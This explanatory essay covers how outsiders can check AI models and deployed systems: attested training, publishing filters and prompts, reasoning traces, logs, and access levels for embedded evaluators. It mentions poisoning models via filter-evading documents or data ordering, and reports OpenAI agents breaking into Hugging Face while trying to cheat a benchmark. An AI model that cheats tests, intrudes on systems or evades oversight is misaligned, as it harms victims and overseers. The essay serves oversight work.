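Attested training lets a user check a model's origin without repeating any of the training. The developer runs the training in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that the machine's owner can't secretly alter. When the program starts, the chip computes a hash of the code and signs it with a key certified by the manufacturer. The code then records hashes of the data it reads and the weights it produces. The user compares this signed report with the published code, data and weights.

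Zingg and colleagues note that the user then has to trust the chip manufacturer instead of the developer. The user also has to believe that nobody has found a way around the chip's protections. So far researchers have demonstrated the method only on small models and fine-tuning, mainly because of hardware limits. Those limits may ease as Nvidia and others add the protection to AI accelerators.

Attested training seems the most promising of these methods for large models because it requires so little of the user. But it can't help with a model like M that the developer has already trained without attestation.

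### Partial checks and the risk of exposure

Defenders of open releases can reply that the risk of detection can be enough to keep a developer honest. A checker can compare the published code with the logs, test the checkpoints in order and retrain part of the model. If she repeats M's midtraining three times and the published result is far outside the range of hers, the developer has to explain the difference. A false recipe also has to look consistent across hundreds of files, and any employee who knows about it could reveal it.

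Zingg and colleagues accept that openness limits what a dishonest developer can do unnoticed, but doubt that it is much of a deterrent when detection is unlikely. Suppose a lie would earn a company $10 million and exposure would cost it $100 million. The risk deters the company only if the chance of exposure is above 10%.

Partial retraining probably exposes some lies better than others. If a developer secretly used a large extra dataset, or trained for twice as long as it claimed, the checkpoints would show signs that a partial retraining could reveal. Adding 250 documents to plant a backdoor might change almost nothing a checker could measure, so the chance of exposure could be far below 10%. Partial checks are therefore decent evidence of how a developer made its model in general, but weak evidence that the model has no backdoor.

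### The risks of publishing recipes

A good training recipe helps competitors, including hostile ones, build capable models sooner. In one harmless case, Gensyn adapted the OLMo 2 recipe to train OPEN-1B instead of inventing its own. This help has limits. Gensyn's engineers followed OLMo 2's advice on stability, but their gradients still slowly grew because of a fault in their own low-precision code.

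Anyone using a published recipe still needs accelerators, electricity and experienced staff. Zingg and colleagues say that published data and code make it easier for a country to train its own model, but that most of the difficulty lies in building the infrastructure and expertise. The marginal risk of releasing a recipe no better than those already public is probably small. It would be larger for a recipe that cut the cost of a leading model by 90%, because many more groups could then afford to train one.

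Intermediate checkpoints may lack the final model's safety training. Releasing them adds little risk if the final weights are public, since people can already remove that training cheaply. The risk is greater if the developer keeps the final model closed.

Whether to release filter code is harder to judge. Zingg and colleagues cite evidence that attackers who know how a developer filters its data can write poisoned documents that pass the filter. This especially worries them because filtering is one of the few safeguards that still work after a developer releases a model's weights. But outsiders need the details of a filter to find its mistakes, and to work out why filtering out hazardous biology worked well in *Deep Ignorance* and apparently did little for gpt-oss.

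A developer can reduce the conflict by publishing the filter after training. An attacker can't add documents to a dataset the developer has already collected, so publishing the filter then does little harm to that model. It could still help someone poison the next model if the developer reuses the filter. In that case, the developer could publish the general method and the amount of text it removed, and show the exact rules only to outside reviewers.

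Developers have less reason to withhold the rest of the pipeline. Researchers have shown that a developer or a dishonest employee can poison a model just by changing the order of harmless training data. Outsiders can check for this only if they can see the data-loading code. Some models on Hugging Face have also come with malicious loading scripts, which reviewers can find as they would in any other software.

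## The deployed system: prompts, safety filters, reasoning traces and logs

In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". According to The Hill's *Grok issues apology after antisemitic posts controversy*, xAI blamed an update to code upstream of the bot and said the cause was "independent of the underlying language model". The update had added outdated instructions to the text the model read. If xAI's account is right, a researcher with Grok's weights, training data and training code would have found no change in them on the day the posts appeared.

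### One question on its way through a system

Suppose a pharmacy chain runs a chatbot built on M, and a customer asks whether she can take two painkillers together.

1. The server puts the pharmacy's system prompt in front of her message.
2. An input filter, often a smaller model, decides whether to let the message through.
3. M reads the text and may write out some reasoning before it answers.
4. M may use a tool, such as a search of a drug database, and read the result.
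5. An output filter checks the answer and can block it.
6. The server records some or all of this in a log.

The customer sees only a reply saying the chatbot can't help. The system prompt may forbid medical advice, or the input filter may have misclassified her question as a sign of self-harm. M may have refused because of its safety training, the database may have been down, or the output filter may have blocked a correct answer. She can reword the question and see when the refusal disappears, but both filters and M may be sensitive to wording, so she still won't know which of them was responsible.

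A researcher who downloads M and asks it the same question tests only the third step. M might answer well on her machine while the pharmacy's bot refuses. M might also answer wrongly on its own but correctly with the drug database.

Some systems even switch models. According to Product Compass's newsletter article *Claude Fable 5 Prompting*, filters on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reroute about 5% of sessions to another model, Claude Opus 4.8, and notify the user. PureSource News reports that these filters look for questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Someone who tests Fable 5 on 500 biology questions may therefore be testing two models. If Fable 5 answered 400 of them with 80% accuracy and Opus 4.8 answered the other 100 with 70% accuracy, the overall score would be 78%, which is not the accuracy of either model.

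Two products can also run on the same weights. According to a copy of Fable 5's prompt posted online as *Claude Fable 5's system prompt leaked*, Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share an underlying model. Fable 5 has extra safety measures, while approved organisations can use Mythos 5 without them.

### What developers publish of their system prompts

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that Google DeepMind and Meta published no system prompts for their leading models. xAI published prompts for Grok on its website and on X, as well as text it adds to API requests. xAI still listed this collection on its GitHub page in September 2026.

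Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that the company publishes one version of the core prompt for each current Claude model, the version it uses in some chats with web search turned off. It doesn't publish the versions for other chats, including those with web search on. The core prompt also doesn't apply to the API, so a researcher who tests Claude through the API isn't testing what people use in the app.

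Even so, readers have learned a lot from the published part. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) compared the prompts for Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1. The new prompt has a long section that prohibits reproducing lyrics, poems and passages from books, even if the user pastes in a song line by line. It also rules out drawing known characters, and gives the example of a parent who wants a fast blue hedgehog on a birthday banner. Willison sent Claude that request and got the refusal the prompt prescribes. Without the published text, he might have thought Anthropic had retrained the model to refuse.

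Willison suspects that Anthropic added the section because of a lawsuit by two music publishers that had been in the news a few days earlier. That is plausible, but the prompt doesn't include a reason. An AI-written summary in his collection also lists some rules that Anthropic dropped. To discourage dependence on the chatbot, Anthropic had instructed Claude in the old prompt not to thank people for reaching out or invite them to keep talking. Researchers studying such dependence would have trouble detecting this change from conversations alone.

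Removing a rule from a system prompt doesn't necessarily change the model's behaviour. An analysis published by O'Reilly found that Anthropic had removed several short fixes for trick questions when it moved from Claude 3.7 to Claude 4. Claude 4 still counted the Rs in "strawberry" correctly, so training had probably made that fix unnecessary. *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt* (Willison, 2025) compares system prompts to warning signs, which often mean that someone has already done something foolish.

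Fable 5.1's output to Willison also described rules for ending abusive conversations. These rules weren't in the published prompt, and the output attributed them to separate blocks of text for tools, memory and other features. A model can make up details of its instructions, so this is weak evidence of what the rules are. But Anthropic's page confirms that unpublished versions of the prompt exist.

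### How far Grok's published prompts helped

xAI began publishing its prompts after an earlier incident. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) describes an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt on 14 May 2025, after which the bot made claims about violence against white people in South Africa. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, xAI promised to publish its prompts so that the public could comment on every change, and to stop employees from editing them without a review.

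The "MechaHitler" posts came less than two months later. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports xAI's explanation. A faulty update was live for 16 hours, and xAI's staff experimented with the instructions and traced the behaviour to three passages. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", and another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. If the other posts in a thread were hateful, Grok tended to join in.

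Willison pointed out that the line about political correctness was missing from the history of xAI's published prompts. The company was updating its public collection by hand, so outsiders who checked it during the incident would have been reading the wrong text. He recommended that xAI publish each new prompt automatically when it goes into use.

Even the right prompt text would not have fully explained Grok's behaviour. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior* notes that xAI disclosed little about Grok's training data or how it shaped the model's behaviour. Another model given the same three passages might have produced replies that were rude but no worse. To find out how much Grok's training contributed, an outsider would need to run several models with the same prompt and posts.

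Publishing a system prompt usually adds little risk. Attackers can study the rules for gaps, but prompts often leak anyway. Prompts that users can't see may be more dangerous. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 is more likely than recent Claude models to follow system prompts that tell it to state things it knows to be false. A pharmacy could use such a prompt to make its bot exaggerate the benefits of its own brand, and customers couldn't easily tell whether the false claim came from the pharmacy or the model.

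### Published and secret safety filters

François, Péran and colleagues (2025), in *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, report on a second Columbia Convening, held in San Francisco in November 2024. They note that most closed models available through an API come with some built-in protection, such as filters, while developers who use open models have to assemble their own. Published guard models, such as Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma, make this much easier. They classify messages or answers as safe or unsafe. A small company like the pharmacy could use one without collecting thousands of dangerous messages to train its own.

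Outsiders can also measure a published guard model's errors. Suppose a tester runs one on 10,000 messages, 100 of them dangerous. The model catches 90 of these and wrongly blocks 2% of the 9,900 harmless messages, or 198. It detects 90% of the dangerous messages, but more than two-thirds of the 288 messages it blocks are harmless. The tester can repeat the measurement in Finnish or Swahili, or with real questions from pharmacy customers.

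Most guard models produce a score, and the operator chooses the threshold above which the system blocks a message. A tester with the scores can see how the errors change with the threshold. François and colleagues point out that developers can't calculate average precision, a common measure of performance across thresholds, for closed services that don't return scores.

When a filter is secret, a tester often can't tell whether the filter or the model refused a request. Sending hundreds of dangerous test messages may also get her account suspended. In the Product Compass article, Anthropic's Boris Cherny admits that Fable 5's filters are "trigger-happy". The 5% rerouting figure doesn't show how often they reroute questions by mistake, because it also includes questions they rerouted correctly.

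The published filters that François and colleagues reviewed covered only some kinds of harmful content and mostly handled English text in chatbots. An open filter can make a safety test less reliable. One benchmark on their list uses Llama Guard to judge whether a model's answers are safe. If the pharmacy also used Llama Guard as its output filter, the test could miss the dangerous answers that the filter let through.

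The main argument for secrecy is that a published filter is easier to evade. Someone who wants to misuse the pharmacy's bot can test different wordings against a copy of the filter on their own computer, then send only one that passes. With a secret filter, every failed attempt reaches the operator, who may notice a pattern.

François and colleagues cite the US cybersecurity agency CISA, which describes a consensus among security experts that open security tools help defenders more than attackers. This may not apply fully to filters, because an attacker needs only one wording that gets through and can search for it in private. But a published filter is easier to repair than a published model, because the pharmacy wants its own filter to work and so has reason to install an update.

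An operator can also use a published guard model, set its own threshold and add a private filter. Outsiders can then measure the guard model's errors, but the whole system's errors will be different.

### What reasoning traces reveal

A reasoning trace is the text that a reasoning model writes before its answer. Anyone who runs an open-weight reasoning model can read the raw trace. The operator of a closed model may show users the raw trace, only a summary of it, or neither.

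A visible trace can reveal behaviour that neither the answer nor the system prompt would explain. In *Grok*, Willison (July 2025) described asking Grok 4 for a one-word answer about whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine. The trace showed Grok searching for Musk's views on the subject before it answered "Israel". The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* reports that Grok ran similar searches when asked about abortion and immigration, but not when asked about the best type of mango.

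Willison found nothing about Musk's opinions in Grok's system prompt or in the instructions for its search tool. He guessed that when asked for its opinion, the model used what it had learned about who owned xAI and looked up that person's views. xAI later gave much the same explanation and added an instruction that Grok should not base its answers on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Someone who saw only Grok's answer, "Israel", could not have discovered that the model had looked up Musk's views.

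Willison had much more trouble with Grok 4 Heavy, a version that showed less of how it produced its answers. It seemed to output its own system prompt, but the text might have been the ordinary Grok 4 prompt, retrieved through a web search. Willison (2025) concluded that the lack of transparency made it impossible to tell which it was.

The logged searches are stronger evidence than the reasoning in the trace. If the software logged a search by Grok for Musk's posts, the search took place. The trace also contained a sentence suggesting that Musk's stance could provide context, but the model generated that sentence, and it may not give the real reason for the search or the answer. A model can use information it never mentions in its trace, or write a justification for an answer it would have given anyway.

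To find out whether Musk's views affected the answer, a tester would have to remove his posts from the search results and ask the question many more times. One trace isn't enough, because the same question can produce different searches. For another user, Grok searched for its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine". When Willison asked whom "one" should support, he got a long comparison of both sides.

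Summaries are easier to read than raw traces, but they may leave out the sentence an evaluator needs. A summary of Grok's trace that read only "consulted several sources" would have been accurate but of almost no use.

Technical restrictions can also hinder evaluators. Anthropic explains in its documentation for Fable 5.1 that some other models can't read the blocks containing Fable's reasoning. If a system switches to one of those models during a conversation, the API drops the blocks, and developers are told only if they have turned on a special report. Changing the system prompt or an earlier message also causes an error on the next request if a reasoning block comes after the change. An evaluator therefore can't change an earlier instruction and replay the conversation with the old reasoning left in place.

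### Copying a model through its outputs

Developers worry that competitors will use traces to train rival models, a practice called distillation. A competitor can send a model thousands of questions and train its own model on the answers. Traces are especially useful for this because a model can learn much more from a worked solution to a mathematics problem than from the final number. A raw trace can also include dangerous details that the model leaves out of its answer.

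In February 2026 Anthropic claimed that others had copied Claude's outputs on a mass scale. The best evidence would be Anthropic's own records of who sent which requests, which outsiders can't inspect. Even with those records, they might struggle to distinguish copying from legitimate heavy use, since a company running large evaluations also sends huge numbers of similar questions.

Hiding reasoning traces makes copying a model less effective, but competitors can still train on its answers. It also removes evidence that safety researchers need. A developer could reduce this conflict by showing raw traces only to approved evaluators.

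### What logs add to an investigation

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* works through an invented incident at a financial advice company whose AI assistant is built on another developer's model. Over several weeks, the assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product, then makes an unauthorised transaction. Someone may have poisoned the model's fine-tuning data, altered a document that the assistant searches, or hidden instructions in text that it reads. A model update or weak checks on the transaction tool could also be responsible.

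| Investigator | Evidence | Finding | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Weights and fine-tuning data, as well as information about deployment | Poisoned fine-tuning examples are linked to the behaviour | High |
| Advice company | Prompts, logs, stored documents and tool calls | The suspicious document does not reproduce the behaviour by itself, and the transaction checks ran as configured | Medium |
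| Outside regulator | Outputs, and whatever the others hand over | The assistant behaved harmfully again and again, for unknown reasons | Low |

The company's logs weaken two of the possible explanations but don't identify the cause. Without the logs, the company would know little more than the regulator. The confidence ratings are judgements about an imaginary case. The "high" rating may be too generous, since according to the paper, methods for tracing behaviour to training data are often approximate and hard to reproduce.

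The evidence also disappears at different speeds. A chip may overwrite the model's activations within a single request. The full text the model read, including the system prompt and any retrieved documents, usually disappears after the request unless the operator logs it. The weights and training data last much longer, but the developer normally keeps them private. An operator therefore has to decide what to record before anything goes wrong. Hugging Face's quick reconstruction of the July 2026 break-in depended on a log it was already keeping.

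Another problem for the regulator in the invented case is that the developer has updated the model since the incident. The paper proposes "model version attestation", a verifiable, dated record of the exact model, settings and retrieved documents used to produce each answer. A simple version could attach a hash of the model version and system prompt to every answer. Grok's users would then have seen the hash change in July 2025, even if xAI had kept the prompt secret.

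The European Union's AI Act will require high-risk systems to log events automatically and providers to report serious incidents. These duties will give investigators better records, but the Act doesn't define attestation of this kind.

Logs are also useful before anyone reports an incident. In *AI safety is not a model property*, a 2024 essay in AI Snake Oil, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a company can detect misuse more reliably from an account's hundreds of requests than a model can from a single request. They see this monitoring as a possible safety advantage of closed models, but note that developers had published little evidence of how well it worked. They suggest that anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, should have to monitor for misuse and report it.

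Published monitoring results are hard to check without the logs. For example, Anthropic reports that its monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found no sandbagging, openly malicious actions or long-term strategic deception. That is reassuring only if the monitoring would have caught such behaviour, so outsiders need to know what share of it the monitoring misses.

Recording all this puts customers' privacy at risk. The pharmacy's log would record their illnesses, medicines and perhaps suicidal thoughts. Keeping it longer would help investigators but make a leak more damaging. The pharmacy could publish counts of blocked questions and known errors, and show individual conversations only to investigators who need them.

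### Safety in context

Narayanan and Kapoor mainly argue that most questions about misuse can't be answered at the level of the model. A phishing email may say only that a deadline is near and the recipient should click a link. The harm is in the linked page, which the model has no access to. To refuse every phishing email, the model would have to refuse to write ordinary emails too. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore favour defences where the attack takes place, such as email scanners and lists of malicious websites.

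Safety engineers have long taken a similar view of other machines. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) explain that engineers traditionally assess a system in the setting where people will use it. For a self-driving car, this includes the road layout, speed limits and weather. Safety research on leading AI models, by contrast, usually examines the model without a particular use in mind.

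In *When Openness Fails*, Paris and Rismani (2025) apply this reasoning to openness. They imagine an organisation that builds a language model for a minority dialect and publishes its weights, code and training data under permissive licences. The organisation hopes that speakers of the dialect will adapt the model and become less dependent on outside technology. But the speakers may not have the computers or the expertise, and they may not know that "open source" means they can change the model. The release could include every component on an openness checklist and still not make them any more independent.

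Their example is about the benefits of openness, not the dangers of a model, but the same reasoning applies to outside checks if no independent group can afford to run M.

*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, sums up the objection in its title. Some protections belong in the model, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept a few exceptions themselves. Child sexual abuse material is harmful whatever anyone does with it, so a model should refuse to produce it in any setting.

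Biological weapons may be a bigger exception than they allowed. In 2024 they argued that the information was already easy to find and that the laboratory work was the hard part. Since then, OpenAI has tested how well gpt-oss corrects laboratory procedures, which is part of that work, and *Deep Ignorance* has shown that filtering training data can keep some dangerous knowledge out of a model. A tester can measure both without knowing who will use the model, but the results don't show whether a particular person could get the materials or do the work.

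A single open component can also be enough to settle the narrower question of whether it contains a particular thing. Readers of the public tests in SWE-bench Verified could see that one task required a function name that was not in the bug report. Researchers used LAION's public list to confirm that it contained links to child abuse images. Anthropic's published prompt shows that the company told Claude to refuse requests for song lyrics.

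Nobody can find out in this way whether the pharmacy's bot is safe for its customers. A tester would have to ask the running system realistic questions, including questions from people who leave out an important detail or misunderstand the reply. She would also have to check what happens after a refusal, because a customer who can quickly reach a pharmacist is in much less danger than one who gives up and guesses.

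## Controlled access in place of public release

Developers keep logs private to protect customers, hide test questions so that models can't learn them, and withhold weights to prevent misuse. They can still show all three to a few chosen outsiders. If those outsiders are competent and honest, the public gets an assessment from people who have seen the evidence, without the developer releasing it to attackers or competitors.

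Financial auditing works in much the same way. Auditors read a company's private accounts and publish an opinion, which investors rely on without seeing those accounts. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose similar audits for the leading AI companies. They argue that publication alone can't create justified trust, because many important details are legitimately secret and take an expert to interpret. Anthropic, itself a developer, makes the same case in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), saying that some information about its safety work would help malicious people and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive.

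### Ways to let outsiders in

A research interface keeps M's weights on the company's servers but lets an approved researcher request activations, token probabilities or a fine-tuning run. This is often called structured access. The company can record every request and close the account when the project ends. Some risk remains. Charnock and colleagues cite research in which outsiders used a closed model's probabilities to work out details of its architecture.

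More sensitive material can stay in a room at the company's offices, where evaluators read documents under supervision or work on monitored computers. Companies already use such "clean rooms" before mergers, when a buyer needs to examine another company's secrets but the deal may still fall through.

A secure enclave, a protected area of a chip like those used for attested training, could keep both the company's weights and the evaluator's questions private. The company would load M's weights, the evaluator would load her questions, and each would see only the agreed result. Testers of closed models normally send their questions to the developer, but she would not have to. Brundage and colleagues report that OpenMined, a nonprofit, has tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

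If evaluators get a model before its release, the company can still fix a problem or delay the launch. But the company may keep changing the model during the test, so customers may get a different version from the one the evaluators examined.

Refusals can hide what a model is able to do, so some developers give evaluators a "helpful-only" version that they never release to the public. This version has not been trained to refuse, and evaluators can also switch off the filters around it. OpenAI and Anthropic have also given the UK institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, several versions of their filters, along with the filters' scores and lists of known weaknesses, so that the institutes could look for other weaknesses.

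The deepest form of access places outside staff inside the company for weeks or months. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, makes the main argument for it in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Until recently, outsiders usually tested the last checkpoint shortly before release. But a model can do damage while its developer is still training it or using it internally. Apollo says that testing final checkpoints could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

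### Three levels of access to a model

In January 2026 Charnock and colleagues proposed three Access Levels for outside tests of dangerous capabilities. Each level includes everything in the one before.

| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box queries to the model and its checkpoints, a helpful-only version, raw reasoning traces, a switch for the filters | System prompt and tools, topics kept in or out of the training data, how the filters work and perform, brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days |
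| AL2 | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, token probabilities, control over sampling, the filters' responses | Sampling settings, tool configurations, detailed methods of internal tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | Activations, gradients, fine-tuning towards any goal, direct access to the filters | Breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports and transcripts, filter thresholds, rules on employees' access | More than 20 business days |

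An evaluator at AL1 can report that she found a dangerous ability, or that she found none with ordinary methods. At AL2 she can also fine-tune M to bring out abilities that prompting doesn't reveal, which makes her estimate of the worst case more reliable. At AL3 she can also search the activations for signs of sandbagging and check the company's published results against its full records. The auditing experiments described earlier suggest, however, that access to activations doesn't guarantee success. Charnock and colleagues think AL1 may be enough for minor updates and low-risk models. They suggest AL2 for large jumps in ability and AL3 when the decision to release depends on the result.

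Deeper access can partly make up for a short test. An evaluator who makes 10,000 attempts a day has a 39% chance of seeing a one-in-100,000 behaviour within five days and an 86% chance within 20 days. If she can also see token probabilities, she may need far fewer attempts.

Developers often fell short of even AL1, at least in the time they gave evaluators. Outside evaluators had only about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Developers had sometimes granted parts of AL2, such as fine-tuning or token probabilities, and Charnock and colleagues consider the whole level "clearly within reach". They found no case in which outside evaluators had tried white-box access to a closed model.

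Brundage and colleagues also concluded that, up to December 2025, most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary users and only a few got more. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) lists grey-box access as typical for trusted third-party auditors. That may be true of AI systems in general, but it seems too optimistic for the leading developers.

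### Four levels of assurance about a company

An evaluator with everything in AL3 could still reach the wrong conclusion about a company by examining the wrong model. The company might show her its filtered product while its staff use a more capable model with fewer restrictions. Brundage and colleagues therefore grade audits by how much confidence each can give about the company as a whole, and they call the grades AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

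| Level | Length and access | Example of a claim it supports | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months, with black-box access to several versions, some private documents and interviews with key staff | The auditor found no sign in three weeks that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
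| AAL-2 | Months, with grey-box access, internal safety documents, some training data and interviews across departments | The company's own tests give the results it reported, and it followed its release rules | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Years, with white-box access to all models, continuous monitoring and the right to examine anything | The company has made no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring tools or chips, collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
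| AAL-4 | Permanent, with several independent teams, tamper-evident logs and surprise inspections | The company kept to agreed restrictions, even if it was trying to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

The costs are loose estimates, and many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that might carry out such audits. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all leading AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Only AAL-1 was practical in January 2026, and they count METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks among the first audits at that level. They thought AAL-2 might be ready by mid-2026 and the two highest levels no earlier than 2027.

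The levels in the two schemes don't match exactly. Charnock and colleagues put the model's scores for possible next tokens in the second level, while Brundage and colleagues include them in the first. A company that advertises "level 2" access therefore needs to say which scheme it is using.

### What the EU Code of Practice asks for

Under the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, developers who sign it should give external evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. The Code doesn't define appropriate access, but according to Charnock and colleagues it treats at least 20 business days as appropriate time for most evaluations. Where relevant to the risk and the type of test, evaluators should also get the training data, the test sets, earlier results, the system prompt and the model specification, which sets out how the model should behave.

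For monitoring after release, the Code also requires signatories to give outside evaluators the versions of the model with the fewest safeguards, along with their reasoning traces. Charnock and colleagues infer that evaluators probably need the same versions for a full risk assessment, and that AL1 is therefore the minimum the Code requires. They acknowledge that the Code could be read differently. A developer might argue, for example, that a test of hacking ability doesn't require any of the training data. A one-week test would be harder to defend, and Charnock and colleagues found no developer that appeared to have given outsiders more than 20 business days.

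### METR's review of the Hugging Face attack

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate, two from METR and one from another AI safety nonprofit. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* says the agents were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. Hugging Face's log could show what the agents did on its systems, but reconstructing the agents' side of the attack required records that only OpenAI had.

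The researchers had little time to read these records. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they began with two days on site and had six in total. They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had much worse judgement and were much less reliable than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

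The public learned much more from the review than it would have from OpenAI's own account alone. But if one of the review's details came from a mistaken AI summary, another researcher would need the same records to find the mistake.

### Whether companies have kept their promises since September

In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check that the company followed its safety practices, report incidents and help assess finished models and the training process. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. Later that month, both companies signed a voluntary White House accord that included independent outside evaluation.

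AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with over 100 signatories, set out what would make such arrangements credible. It called for companies to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them the same access as highly privileged employees. The evaluators should have no other significant business with the company, publish their methods and findings, and be protected from retaliation. Some signatories lead organisations that hope to do this work, such as Transluce, a nonprofit research lab.

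Anthropic has begun to keep its promise. On 15 October it announced that a METR team was starting to receive employee-like access and would publish the results of its risk assessments. It is also working with SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and that the two already run a joint business group. Accenture therefore doesn't appear to meet the Forum's condition on other business.

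OpenAI has so far made narrower agreements with four organisations, which it announced on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes each organisation's work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give more details of the terms of those two organisations' agreements.

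| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' alignment and controls | Six people for four months, with public reports |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring, especially in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Less extensive than METR's own proposal for such assessments |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Six weeks from early December |
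| Goodfire, an interpretability company | Models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish findings |

According to OpenAI, assessors can get access to checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and can talk with staff, depending on what each evaluation needs. This goes well beyond black-box access, but employees get more. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

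In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR report from Boise State Public Radio, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complains that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them but isn't on the approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such evaluations exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

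Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors. He thinks the programme plausibly meets OpenAI's commitment under the White House accord but not Altman's earlier promise. That seems right, unless the later phases go much further.

Evaluators also gain little from permission to interview staff who are afraid to talk. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, that fear could keep evaluators from hearing about problems that nobody has written down.

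### Protection for people who test in good faith

An invited evaluator has an agreement that sets out what she may do, but a researcher who sends M hundreds of dangerous prompts through an ordinary account has no such protection. The company may close the researcher's account, and she may fear a lawsuit for breaking its terms of use.

A safe harbour is a law or promise that protects people who test in good faith. Brundage and colleagues recommend targeted safe harbours for safety researchers and auditors, provided they follow established good practice. They also want to avoid a "liability gap", in which people harmed by a careless test have nobody to hold responsible.

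The AI Evaluator Forum asks companies to protect embedded evaluators from retaliatory lawsuits. It also wants evaluators' funding to be secure even if their reports are unflattering, because a company that can't sue them may still be able to stop paying them.

A safe harbour would let more people test closed models without being chosen by the developer, but it wouldn't give them deeper access. The researcher could safely report that M gave a dangerous answer, but she couldn't find out whether M's training data or a faulty filter was responsible.

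### Where chosen testers can't replace openness

A company can choose evaluators it expects to be friendly. OpenAI must approve every member of Transluce's team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Those grounds are sensible, but a company could use the same power to keep out a critic. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that even METR isn't independent enough. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that the research centre where it works also hosts some of those employees.

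Independent selection of auditors would help. Brundage and colleagues propose accrediting auditors and creating a body to oversee them, modelled on the one that oversees financial auditors in the United States. At AAL-3 and above, someone other than the company would have to pay the auditors. These are still proposals, and for now developers choose who gets access.

The public may also see only part of what evaluators find. Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI can request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information. The Forum would allow redactions only for a short list of reasons, such as security and privacy, and would set a time limit on the process. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before publication. A delay makes sense for a security flaw that attackers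 could use, but customers keep using the faulty product in the meantime.

The agreement also bars Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though one of the main arguments for embedding evaluators was that models can cause harm before they are released. If Transluce found that such a model deceived its testers, the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board would receive the full findings, but the public would not.

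In response, evaluators have negotiated the right to describe the limits of their work. Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work, and Transluce will publish what access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. These rights are valuable because they let readers distinguish cases where evaluators found no problems from cases where they couldn't check, although readers still can't know what the evaluators would have found.

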